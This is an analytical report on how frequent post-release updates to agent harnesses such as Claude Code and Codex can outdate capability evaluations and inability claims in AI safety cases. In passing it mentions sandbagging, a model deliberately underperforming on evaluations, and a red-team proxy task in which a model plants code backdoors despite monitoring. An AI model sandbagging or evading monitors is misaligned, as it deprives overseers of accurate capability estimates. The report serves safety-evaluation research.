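# Product agent updates after release and the capability evaluations they outdate

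## What an inability claim says, and what a product adds to the model

Companies that build large AI models complete pre-deployment evaluations, which test each new model for dangerous capabilities before its release. They check, for example, whether the model could break into well-defended computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. The companies use the results to make a decision under a written policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the company must put stronger safeguards in place. An inability claim is the statement that a model stays below a threshold, which the developer can offer as a reason to think the model is safe.

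Most people use the model through a product, such as a coding assistant or an agent that operates a computer. The company keeps improving that product for months after release, often without changing the model in it. The pre-deployment evaluation then describes a combination of model and software that the company no longer ships. Whether the inability claim still holds depends on its exact meaning.

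### How a test score becomes a claim about danger

Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model would help a novice attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, harmless exercises where success should go together with the dangerous ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, divides the work into four steps, using software sabotage as its example. First, the evaluator picks a risk metric, here the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model plants in a developer's code over a deployment. Second, the evaluator builds a proxy task, here a set of programming problems on which the model tries to plant backdoors despite monitoring. The third step is elicitation, which tries to bring out the model's best performance by having a red team (people who play the attacker) prompt it to carry out the most promising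 attacks. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from these results to the real deployment.

An evaluation's final number should be an upper bound that the model will not exceed, whoever uses it and however hard they try. An ordinary benchmark score only records what a model achieved on one occasion. A model can fail a proxy task it is capable of because the prompt was poor, it lacked a tool or it declined to help. Elicitation has to remove such causes until the remaining failures come from the model's own limits.

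The elicitation effort also has to match the people the developer worries about. Redwood Research uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work in which a red team stands in for adversaries who might fine-tune the model or build software around it. The bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as those adversaries. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try the same thing. But this comparison is no longer simple when a product is under continuous development, because the model or its surroundings keep changing.

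### Model, harness and product agent

A model here is a trained network with fixed weights, the numbers set by training, that takes in text or images and produces output. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It consists of the prompts, tools, context handling, memory and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. Many researchers call it a "scaffold". A product agent is a model plus the harness a developer ships it in, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

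Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on refunds. A programmer pastes the refund function into a chat window and asks the bare model to fix it. The model has not seen the file that holds the tax rates and cannot run the code it writes. If the code is wrong, the attempt ends unless the programmer comes back with the error message.

With a shell (a program that executes typed commands), the project's files and a test runner, the same model can request a search for every mention of refunds. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then open the tax file, change two lines, run the tests, see one fail and try again. Each round is a new call to the same network, but the harness has supplied missing information and a chance to recover from mistakes.

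Repeated attempts can raise the success rate without any change to the model's weights. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, the attempts are independent and the tests catch every wrong answer, then at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The actual gain is usually smaller, because real attempts are not independent and real tests miss errors.

Harnesses can also let a model work on longer tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context limit. Compaction summarises or trims earlier work so that an agent can continue past that limit. A subagent is a separate session of a model, with its own context, that another agent starts and gives part of a task. A developer can add either to a product long after the model's release, or build a new product on the old model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had been out since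 the start of September when OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its safety documentation on 29 September to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by the model.

### The claim in symbols

Write *m* for the model, *h* for a harness and *b* for a compute budget, the amount of computation an attempt may use. Let *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*) be the score the model reaches on the proxy tasks with that harness and budget, and let *C* be the score that stands for the capability threshold. The inability claim is then:

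*S*(*m*, *h*, *b*) < *C* for every *h* in *H*(*T*) and every *b* ≤ *B*

Here *H*(*T*) is the set of harnesses that the relevant actor can obtain by date *T*, and *B* is the largest budget available to that actor. *T* is later than the date of the claim, because the developer will rely on the claim for as long as the model stays in use.

The test supplies one instance of this, a score *s*₀ = *S*(*m*, *h*₀, *b*₀) that falls below *C*. The evaluated configuration is the exact model, harness, tools and budget that produced that score. A careful evaluator tries several harnesses and budgets and reports the best result. This narrows the gap between the test and the claim but cannot close it, because nobody can test a harness that does not exist yet.

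To support an inability claim, the developer also needs the premise that no combination of obtainable harness and affordable budget will raise the score by *C* − *s*₀ or more. This difference between the threshold *C* and the test result *s*₀ is the safety margin, which has to cover both error and later improvement.

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test with a threshold of 60. Three months after release, the company ships a better harness, and the same model scores 52. The inability claim is still true, but the margin has shrunk from 20 points to 8. Another update raises the score to 63, and the claim becomes false. The original 40 is still a correct measurement of the configuration that was tested, but the claim also relied on an assumption about how much the harness could improve, and that assumption was wrong.

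*H*(*T*) rarely shrinks as *T* increases, because published code stays available, although a company can withdraw a product that runs on its own servers. So the best score an actor can get tends to rise or stay level over time, even if nobody retrains the model.

How much a product update adds depends on the actor. A state intelligence agency can write its own harness, perhaps a better one than any company sells, so an improvement to a commercial coding agent may give it nothing new. For a person who cannot program, *H*(*T*) is roughly the list of products on offer. Product updates can therefore most easily overturn inability claims about novices, who are the subject of many such claims.

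### A published inability argument

Developers usually leave much of this reasoning implicit. One way to write it out is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. The paper stresses that engineers in safety-critical industries maintain the document from the start of development until decommissioning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for current models. Its central argument is inability, meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

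*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim.

The top claim splits into one about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security, wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional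 experience. The authors recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The proxy tasks in this example are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. To set the passing score, evaluators need to know how well people of each skill level do without the AI system. They then run the model on the tasks, alone or with human help, and compare the results. A score below the apprentice level supports the claim about the attacker, provided the tasks resemble real attacks and the evaluation brought out what the model can do.

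A harness update weakens that last proviso, which the template states as claim C7.x, that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model's capabilities. Goemans and colleagues divide this claim in two. C8.2 rules out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. C8.1 rules out "prosaic underelicitation", in which the evaluators did not try hard enough. A better harness undermines C8.1 if the shipped product now gets more out of the model than the evaluators did, because an attacker with an ordinary subscription can then do the same.

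An update leaves most of the argument intact, including the description of the attacker and the target, the practice tasks, and the scores of unaided humans. But it may expose a gap in the list of evaluation setups. The template treats building an agent around the model as something an attacker "with technical skills" could do. Once a company sells a capable agent ready-made, unskilled attackers can use one too, so a test in which novices only chat with the model no longer covers what they can do.

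The template's definitions leave some room for dispute about how far ahead evaluators must look. Prosaic underelicitation means effort that falls short of the "reasonably foreseeable" elicitation abilities of the attacker in question. State-of-the-art elicitation, the template's most demanding standard, means the methods that people currently consider best. An evaluation can meet this standard on the day of the test and still fall short of what was foreseeable for the following year. When a company plans to ship larger context handling or new tools soon after release, its own roadmap makes the improvement foreseeable, and a test that ignored the roadmap probably wouldn't satisfy C8.1.

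Goemans and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They suggest that evaluators watch public agent leaderboards, code repositories and new papers to see which enhancements people apply to similar models already in use. They acknowledge that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements secret, so they propose setting thresholds conservatively enough that a rise in real-world performance does not immediately mean a dangerous capability. This safety margin works only if it exceeds the gains from later harnesses.

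The template also includes a revision protocol, a written procedure for updating the safety case when circumstances change. The protocol is in the branch on novel attacks, and the template's example of a change is a shift in the threat landscape. The template does not list an upgrade to the developer's own product as a re-evaluation trigger (an event or date that calls for a new assessment). A developer using the template could add this trigger without changing the rest.

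### Where inability claims remain in late 2026

Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it was the simplest available and because developers in 2024 largely relied on it. They contrast it with control, where safeguards prevent the harm, and with trustworthiness, where the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. As models have improved, the leading companies have had to give up some inability claims and depend on these other arguments.

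OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had assessed earlier models at the lower High level. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra could do what the Critical threshold describes, but it could no longer support an inability claim, so it tightened security and paused some internal work.

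By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's summary of the finding is conditional on the model having "the right tools and access", so the judgment applies to the model together with a suitable harness. Astra's benchmark results also came from a special access tier for defensive security work, not the default product.

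OpenAI can no longer make an inability claim for Astra at that threshold. Such a claim covers every obtainable harness, so a single configuration in which the model crosses the threshold refutes it, and no later harness update can change that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, accordingly points to stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Product updates still matter to a safety case based on those protections, because new tools can open routes that the protections do not cover, but the developer must then test the protections rather than the model's limits.

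Anthropic's position is mixed, and for much of cybersecurity and biology it relies on control. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to all users and Mythos to approved organisations. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic acknowledges that the model is capable enough for someone to misuse it in wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build dangerous bioweapons, and gives this as the reason for Fable's safeguards.

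Anthropic still relies on inability claims at higher risk levels. Its CB-1 level concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would catch a dangerous step change in advance. Even when a model already has safeguards, an inability claim determines whether the company must adopt the stronger ones required at the next threshold.

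Anthropic also maintains that its models have not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had not crossed the threshold because it was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and did not speed up progress dramatically enough. Mowshowitz rejects the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

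The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised definitions of the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. In the notation above, Anthropic has redefined *C*, so a claim made under the old definition does not necessarily hold under the new one.

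The evidence on CB-2 shows how closely an inability claim that still holds can depend on the product. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its published safety report on the model, which describes an expert exercise where teams used the model on demanding scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty poorly. These findings are about the model, and they support the inability claim.

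The teams also ran into serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model's capability. To that extent, the exercise measured the harness in use at the time, and Anthropic could fix those faults in an ordinary product update. How much the results would then improve is unknown, and finding out would take considerable effort. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the judgment on the previous version, drew attention to Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR could identify dated from May 2026.

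## How often product agents change after a model is tested

During much of 2026, Anthropic published a new version of Claude Code, its coding agent, nearly once a day and launched a new model about once a month. Most of the new versions of Claude Code contained nothing that would change a test score, but some gave the agent tools it had lacked at the model's release or let it work longer without a person's approval.

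### Claude Code, February to December 2026

Anthropic released version 2.1.32 of Claude Code on 5 February 2026, the day it launched the model Claude Opus 4.6. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.32*, list an optional experimental feature called agent teams, in which several sessions of the model collaborate. Claude also began to record memories as it worked and recall them later.

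Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first recorded version 2.1.335 on 3 December, 301 days later. The last part of the version number had risen by 303, but Anthropic skips some numbers, so it published fewer than 303 versions in that time.

The public registry npm, from which developers install code packages, allows a better count. Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*, a copy of the registry's list from early March, has 348 versions of Claude Code, including 34 of the 40 version numbers from 2.1.32 to 2.1.71. DepScope's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* (2026) put the total at 472 on 24 July, 124 more, when the newest version was 2.1.220. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code*, which tracks releases as they appear, adds another 37 up to 10 September.

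Anthropic published 195 versions in 217 days, or about six a week, and used 82% of the available version numbers. If it kept skipping numbers at the same rate, it had published roughly 250 versions by early December. Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* (2026) lists 20 versions between 7 and 28 May, a similar pace.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record eight model launches in the same 217 days, so the agent had about 24 versions for every model launch. Many of these versions made only tiny changes. Version 2.1.114, for instance, only fixed a crash in one dialog box.

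Other updates changed how the agent works. Anthropic's weekly digest *What's new* (2026) reports that in the week of 8 to 12 June, subagents became able to start their own subagents, with chains of background agents limited to five levels. Anthropic's documentation also describes Projects, a feature that lets a user hand over a stream of related tasks in one conversation. Claude runs the tasks as parallel cloud sessions that share code repositories, instructions and memory.

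Version 2.1.335 of Claude Code contains a command that searches a developer's own agent harness for code written for older models, such as limits on how often the agent may loop, and proposes changes. An update to Claude Code can therefore improve harnesses that other people have built.

### Codex and Claude in Chrome

OpenAI's Codex changes at a similar pace. Its command-line program was at version 0.87.0 in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026), and reached 0.170.0 on 18 November. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) recorded nine versions of the command-line program and six of the desktop app in the 23 days ending that day.

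Here too, a few updates were much larger than the rest. In January OpenAI let one Codex session start other sessions and send them messages. On 16 April OpenAI announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) that Codex could operate the user's computer, remember preferences and take on repeatable work. The company said more than 3 million developers were using Codex each week.

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read and operate web pages. In October 2025 Anthropic made Haiku 4.5 the extension's default model and added the ability to upload images. In November the extension gained scheduled tasks and an option to carry out an approved plan without asking again. By the end of December it could also repeat a workflow the user had recorded and read the browser's error messages. Anthropic made it generally available around the start of July 2026. Someone who tested "Claude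 in Chrome" in September 2025 and again in January 2026 without changing the settings would have tested a different harness the second time, and probably a different model.

Anthropic released control of the whole desktop separately, on 23 March 2026, in a preview that let Claude open files, point and click on the computers of Pro and Max subscribers. Version 2.1.335 later made Claude refuse more actions on macOS and restricted its access to more apps. The user's approval now expires after two hours without computer use, or after 24 hours regardless.

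### What reached users of one model after its release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, after its pre-deployment evaluation. Opus 5 replaced it as the default Opus model in Claude Code on 24 July, but customers could still choose Opus 4.8. As of 31 October, the only withdrawal Anthropic had announced for Opus 4.8 was of a faster way to run it, planned for the end of November (Anthropic, 2026).

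The table lists that release date alongside later changes to Claude Code and the tools it works with. Most of the entries are from Anthropic's weekly digests. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233* records the withdrawal of the task-tracking tools, and Anthropic's changelog records the automatic summaries in October.

| Date (2026) | Weeks after release | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 May | 0 | Claude can write a script that directs dozens to hundreds of subagents |
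| 8–12 June | 2 | Subagents can start their own subagents |
| 29 June–3 July | 5 | Subagents run in the background by default; Claude in Chrome becomes generally available |
| 6–10 July | 6 | The desktop app gains a browser in which Claude can open and operate any site |
| 20–24 July | 8 | An optional plugin uses several agents to search a codebase for security flaws |
| 3–7 August | 10 | Separate sessions can send each other messages on macOS and Linux |
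| 10–14 August | 11 | Subagents can inherit the full conversation by default; auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on three plans; Opus 4.8 and newer models lose the task-tracking tools |
| 31 August–4 September | 14 | Claude can operate a Mac in the background while its owner keeps working |
| 30 October | 22 | The desktop app and the VS Code extension summarise long conversations that the user has left idle |

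Some items didn't reach every user of Opus 4.8 because they depended on the operating system or subscription, and few entries name the models they apply to. A feature's public launch date also doesn't show whether Anthropic tested the model with it, since the company could have used an internal version months earlier. For example, Anthropic released the scripts for directing subagents in the same week as the model, and could easily have tested the two together.

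The plugin that searches for security flaws is most directly relevant to claims about what novices cannot do. It helps programmers repair their own code, but attackers also need to find a flaw first, and someone who could not have built such a multi-agent search in May could install one by late July. The release notes do not show whether the plugin made Opus 4.8 any better at finding flaws.

Claude Code's auto mode affects how long the agent works alone. Claude Code ordinarily stops to ask permission before many actions. In auto mode, a separate classifier instead automatically approves actions it rates as safe and blocks those it rates as risky. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode.

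Frequent model launches limit how much a harness can change between tests, at least for people who use the default model. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 at intervals of 42 to 70 days, and each launch was an opportunity for new tests. Even so, at six versions a week, about 60 versions of Claude Code appear in the longest of those intervals. Customers who choose to keep an older model continue to receive new harness features for much longer.

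### Which updates change what the agent can do

Counting versions is a poor way to judge changes in capability, because one version may contain forty unrelated changes. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an independent tracker, found 564 changes in 22 releases over the four weeks to 29 April 2026. *Claude Code CHANGELOG Viewer* (2026) counted 616 changes in March, up to the 28th.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) gives the full text for versions 2.1.105 to 2.1.114, and the independent tracker gives it for 2.1.120 to 2.1.123. Together, these ranges cover 13 of the 22 releases in April's four weeks and contain 251 entries. Sorting the entries by hand gives the following rough shares.

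| Kind of change | Entries | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on what the agent can achieve | 175 | 70% | A notice counts copied emoji correctly |
| Fix that restores capability | 46 | 18% | A resumed long session can compact its context again |
| Added capability | 16 | 6% | The model can start built-in commands, including a security review |
| Restriction | 8 | 3% | A rule against a command also catches it when another command wraps it |
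| Changed default | 5 | 2% | Some commands that only read files no longer need approval |
| Change that makes the agent worse | 1 | under 1% | A cap on retries causes more requests to fail |

Many of these judgments are debatable, and another reader might classify a dozen or more entries differently. The shares also count every entry equally, although one new tool can matter more than fifty repairs. But the general picture is fairly secure, since well over half of the entries concern display, billing, sign-in and similar matters, and repairs outnumber new capabilities by almost three to one.

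Default settings rarely change, but when they do, the change affects everyone who leaves them alone. One example is the effort level, which controls how much work a model puts into a request. When Opus 4.7 came out in April, Anthropic (2026) introduced a level called "xhigh" and applied it the first time a user switched to the new model. In November, it made subagents that run on a different model from the main conversation use the effort level saved for their own model instead of inheriting the conversation's. A tester who wrote down only "default settings" in both April and November would therefore have recorded two different configurations.

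Repairs can also raise a score. At first, Claude Code did not account for Opus 4.7's full context window of a million tokens (small pieces of text), so it compacted conversations too early. Anthropic fixed this about a week after launch. Tests of the model through Claude Code in its first days probably measured an agent that lost information sooner than necessary. In Codex, an error in passing on system settings made some commands run more than ten times slower until OpenAI fixed it in January. Before the fix, an agent with a time limit would have completed fewer tasks with the same model.

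Changes that make the agent worse are surely more common than one in 251, because companies seldom announce them in advance. They become known later, when someone reports a problem and the developer lists a fix for a "regression" or reverts the change. Version 2.1.105, released on 13 April, introduced at least three such changes. In one, pressing Escape while an outside tool was running could disconnect the entire server that provided the tool. Anthropic fixed this about eleven days later, in version 2.1.120. The retry cap in the table lasted a day. Larger losses can take longer to find, and in 2026 Anthropic published an account of a drop in Claude Code's quality.

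Some updates could make an agent better or worse. In August, Anthropic removed the tools that Opus 4.8 and newer models used to keep task lists, though users can restore them with a setting. The models may no longer have needed the lists, in which case removing the tools saved context, or the change may have hurt performance on some long tasks. Only testing before and after the change would show which happened.

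Restrictions reduce what the agent does in normal use, but they do less to support a claim that it is unable to do something. For example, Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.251 of Claude Code sent all of Claude's browser actions through the program's own permission checks. This protects ordinary users from mistakes, but an attacker can approve the action, or keep using an older version for as long as Anthropic's servers accept it.

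### Who can see a change

Outsiders can follow changes to the client, the part of the product that runs on the user's machine. OpenAI and Anthropic number their client versions and publish notes on them. Users can specify a Codex version in the install command, and organisations can restrict staff to an approved range of Claude Code versions. Trackers such as Tech Dev Notes also report when a new version changes the client's built-in prompts.

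The client's behavior depends on more than its version number. Claude Code fetches feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, from a server. On 6 November Anthropic added a setting that stops the fetching, so that every flag takes the value built into the client. Companies often use such flags to release a feature gradually. In April, Anthropic described a tool for running commands on Windows as "progressively rolling out", so two people with the same version on the same day could have had different tools. OpenAI also mentioned server-side controls over who receives web search in Codex in its January notes.

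Some changes happen entirely on the company's servers. When OpenAI offered its model GPT-5-Codex to developers, it told them that the underlying model snapshot "will be regularly updated". A developer could therefore send the same request to the same model name later and reach different weights. In the previous section's notation, both *m* and *h* would then have changed.

Part of auto mode is likewise no longer visible from outside, because its safety check now runs on Anthropic's servers for many users. Anthropic could make that check stricter or more lenient without publishing a new client, and the agent would then stop more or less often during a task.

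Routing also complicates tests of dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request, Claude Code can retry it on another model instead of refusing. An evaluator who runs cyberattack exercises through the ordinary product may trigger the safeguards repeatedly. Unless the evaluator checks which model answered each request, the score may combine the work of two models.

If an outside laboratory wants to repeat in December a test that a company ran on its coding agent in May, it can install the May client, but that client will connect to December's servers and fetch December's feature flags. A score ten points higher could mean that the first test missed something, that the service has improved, or that the company has switched on a feature that was disabled in the old client, and the laboratory cannot easily tell which. It also cannot confirm the original score *s*₀, so it has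 no firm baseline for judging the safety margin.

Precautions that evaluators take can also change the agent. A laboratory might turn off Claude Code's telemetry, which sends out usage data, to keep its test material confidential. Since November, auto mode with telemetry off has asked about or denied any action that the server cannot check, unless the user restores the older check built into the client. Anthropic also offers a restricted mode, intended for "evaluation harnesses on shared machines", that removes the tools that run commands. Evaluators would learn little from a test in that mode about an agent that customers use with a full command line.

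The developer controls the servers, so it can save the flags, prompts and routing rules in force during each test. Without that record, readers who know the model, the product and the week of the test still can't tell which of about six versions of Claude Code was tested, and each version could have run with any of an unknown number of server configurations.

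## New tools and control of a computer

A new tool can give a model an ability that an evaluation found it lacked, and can do so more directly than most product updates. If a model failed a test because it could not look up a fact, run a program or press a button, the developer can add the missing tool in an ordinary release without changing the model.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a company asks an agent which employees overspent on travel, and the agent has a tool that returns one employee's expenses for one quarter. A call to this tool has four steps:

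1. The harness puts the tool's definition into the model's context. The definition contains a name, a description in plain language and a list of the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and a value for each input, such as an employee number and "Q3", and then stops.
3. The harness checks whether the user's settings allow the request and runs the tool.
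4. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model then answers or requests another tool.

The model only writes text, even when it uses a tool. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes the model as requesting "that you run the tool on its behalf", so a developer needs only a definition and some code to add a tool.

Developers can also improve how an agent uses the tools it already has. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from late 2025, describes five common services whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens of context before the user types anything. Models also confuse tools with similar names. Anthropic added a search tool that loads the definitions of other tools only when the model needs them. On internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised the score of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and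 that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Adding sample requests to the definitions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

Bugs can also leave an agent without its tools. Until April 2026, Claude Code sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard, as automated evaluations normally do, could be missing tools from outside services on the first turn, according to Anthropic's changelog.

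### What a tool adds

Some tasks are impossible without the right tool. In *CADWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, GPT-5.4 finished 17.5% of the tasks with a harness that let it operate a computer and none without it. When a model scores zero because it lacks a tool, the safety margin is unknown, because adding the tool could raise the score to almost any level.

A tool can also make each step of a task more reliable. Suppose a model adds up the expenses of 20 employees by reading through the lists, and gets each total right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 67% of the time. A short program would do the sums correctly every time. This advantage grows with the number of steps.

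Finally, an agent can use tools to check its own work, though it can still check the wrong thing. The coding agent checked its work when it tested its fix for the refund tax. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra changing the backgrounds of two slides, then running code to confirm that the other 64 parts of the file were unchanged. In another task, its program compared an email draft with a saved copy and clicked "Send" only if the two matched.

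### Code execution

Once a model has a tool for running its own programs, earlier findings that it failed at a task may no longer hold if it failed because of arithmetic slips, more data than it could read, or long sequences of operations. The tool helps less when the model lacks knowledge or judgment. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 judged novelty poorly, and running code would probably not have fixed that.

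Several measurements come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. *OS-Helix* (2026) trained a model to use both code and the screen. The trained model completed 52.1% of the tasks with code disabled, and enabling code added 10.6 points. That gain may overstate the value of the tool, since the model had learned to rely on it. But training on examples that mixed code with clicks, instead of clicks alone, added only 3.1 points, so most of the benefit came from having the tool.

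Zhou and colleagues tested fixed models on 82 tasks from OSWorld-v2, which has longer tasks. They started with agents that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, then added a shell, and then let the models write programs that combined shell commands with clicks. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

| Model | Screen control only | With a shell | With programs combining both |
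|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 |

The shell added about 20 points on average, and the combined programs added another 6. The programs let an agent choose its next action based on an intermediate result without another call to the model, but they gave the models no new access to the computer. The scores come from selected runs, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

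Stronger models gained less. The full version of the harness, which also lets the model keep a to-do list and decide when to take screenshots, raised GPT-6 Astra from 67.1 to 75.7 and Claude Opus 5 from 60.7 to 70.1.

Models can also call other tools from inside a program. In the travel example, a program can add up more than 2,000 expense lines and return only the names of the two or three people who overspent, so the model doesn't have to read the lines itself. Anthropic found this cut token use by 37% on complex research tasks. Accuracy rose less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal retrieval test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

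### Browsing

A model's built-in knowledge stops at some point during its training. A browsing tool can therefore undermine a finding that the model lacked current information, such as details of a software flaw disclosed last week. The tool also gives the model access to older facts too obscure for it to have memorised.

How much an agent gains from web search depends on how the harness handles the pages returned. A basic search tool puts whole pages into the context, including much irrelevant text. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a version in which the model writes code to filter the results before they enter the context. Anthropic compared the two versions with no other tools enabled. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are deliberately hard to find, filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% and Sonnet 4.6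 from 33.3% to 46.6%. On DeepsearchQA, where each question has many correct answers, both models gained about 7 points.

Both versions could search the web, so an evaluator could accurately describe a test of either as "with browsing". Anthropic announced the filter on 17 February, twelve days after it released Opus 4.6. A smaller change in April made Claude Code strip formatting code from web pages. On some sites, that code had used up the space allowed for a page before the agent reached any text.

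### Connectors to outside services

Some inability findings assume that a model can give advice but cannot act on it. It might explain how to order a chemical but have no account with a supplier. Connectors weaken that assumption by giving an agent access to services such as email, company databases and code repositories. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A service that describes its tools in this format can work with any agent that supports the standard.

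Anyone can write a connector, so attackers can gain new harnesses even when the model's developer releases nothing. A developer that runs tests only when it updates its own product would miss these harnesses.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, gave 158 MCP tools to agents that had previously worked only through the screen. OpenAI's o3 improved its score from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps per task, and Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. Tools save steps. Installing an extension in a code editor took at least four steps through the screen and one with a tool. The tighter limit may therefore explain part of o3's larger gain. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude 4 Sonnet scored zero through the screen alone and 16.7% with the tools.

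These gains may be somewhat inflated. The researchers created 72 of their 264 candidate tools by having o3 solve the benchmark's own tasks in code and then turning the solutions into tools. Reviewers removed those that fitted only one task, but the rest may still suit this benchmark better than ordinary connectors.

The agents also used the tools poorly. Even the best agent both finished the task and chose correctly between the tools and the screen only 36.3% of the time. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a finding that adding MCP tools without further adaptation can make a screen-control agent worse. So an evaluator who switches on every available tool may not measure the model's best performance, since a smaller selection might score higher.

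### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference files. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and reads the rest if the skill seems relevant. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex can load skills written in it.

Skills can undermine a finding that a model did not know the right procedure. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without human-written skills. The skills contained general expertise, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. The experiment had no comparison with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could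 come simply from the extra text in the context.

The average gain was 18.9 points in cybersecurity and 28.8 in natural science. Companies often claim that their systems lack certain capabilities in these areas, but the tasks were ordinary professional work, and only seven were in cybersecurity. On one intrusion detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

When the models wrote their own skills first, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that testing a model with instructions it wrote itself will show what it could do with an expert's. A novice probably couldn't write good instructions either, but could download them. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public and partner collections.

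Evaluators may not know how much of the resulting danger to attribute to the model. If an expert publishes clear instructions for an attack, a novice might benefit from them without any AI. To measure the model's contribution, an evaluator would need to compare novices who have both the instructions and the model with novices who have only the instructions.

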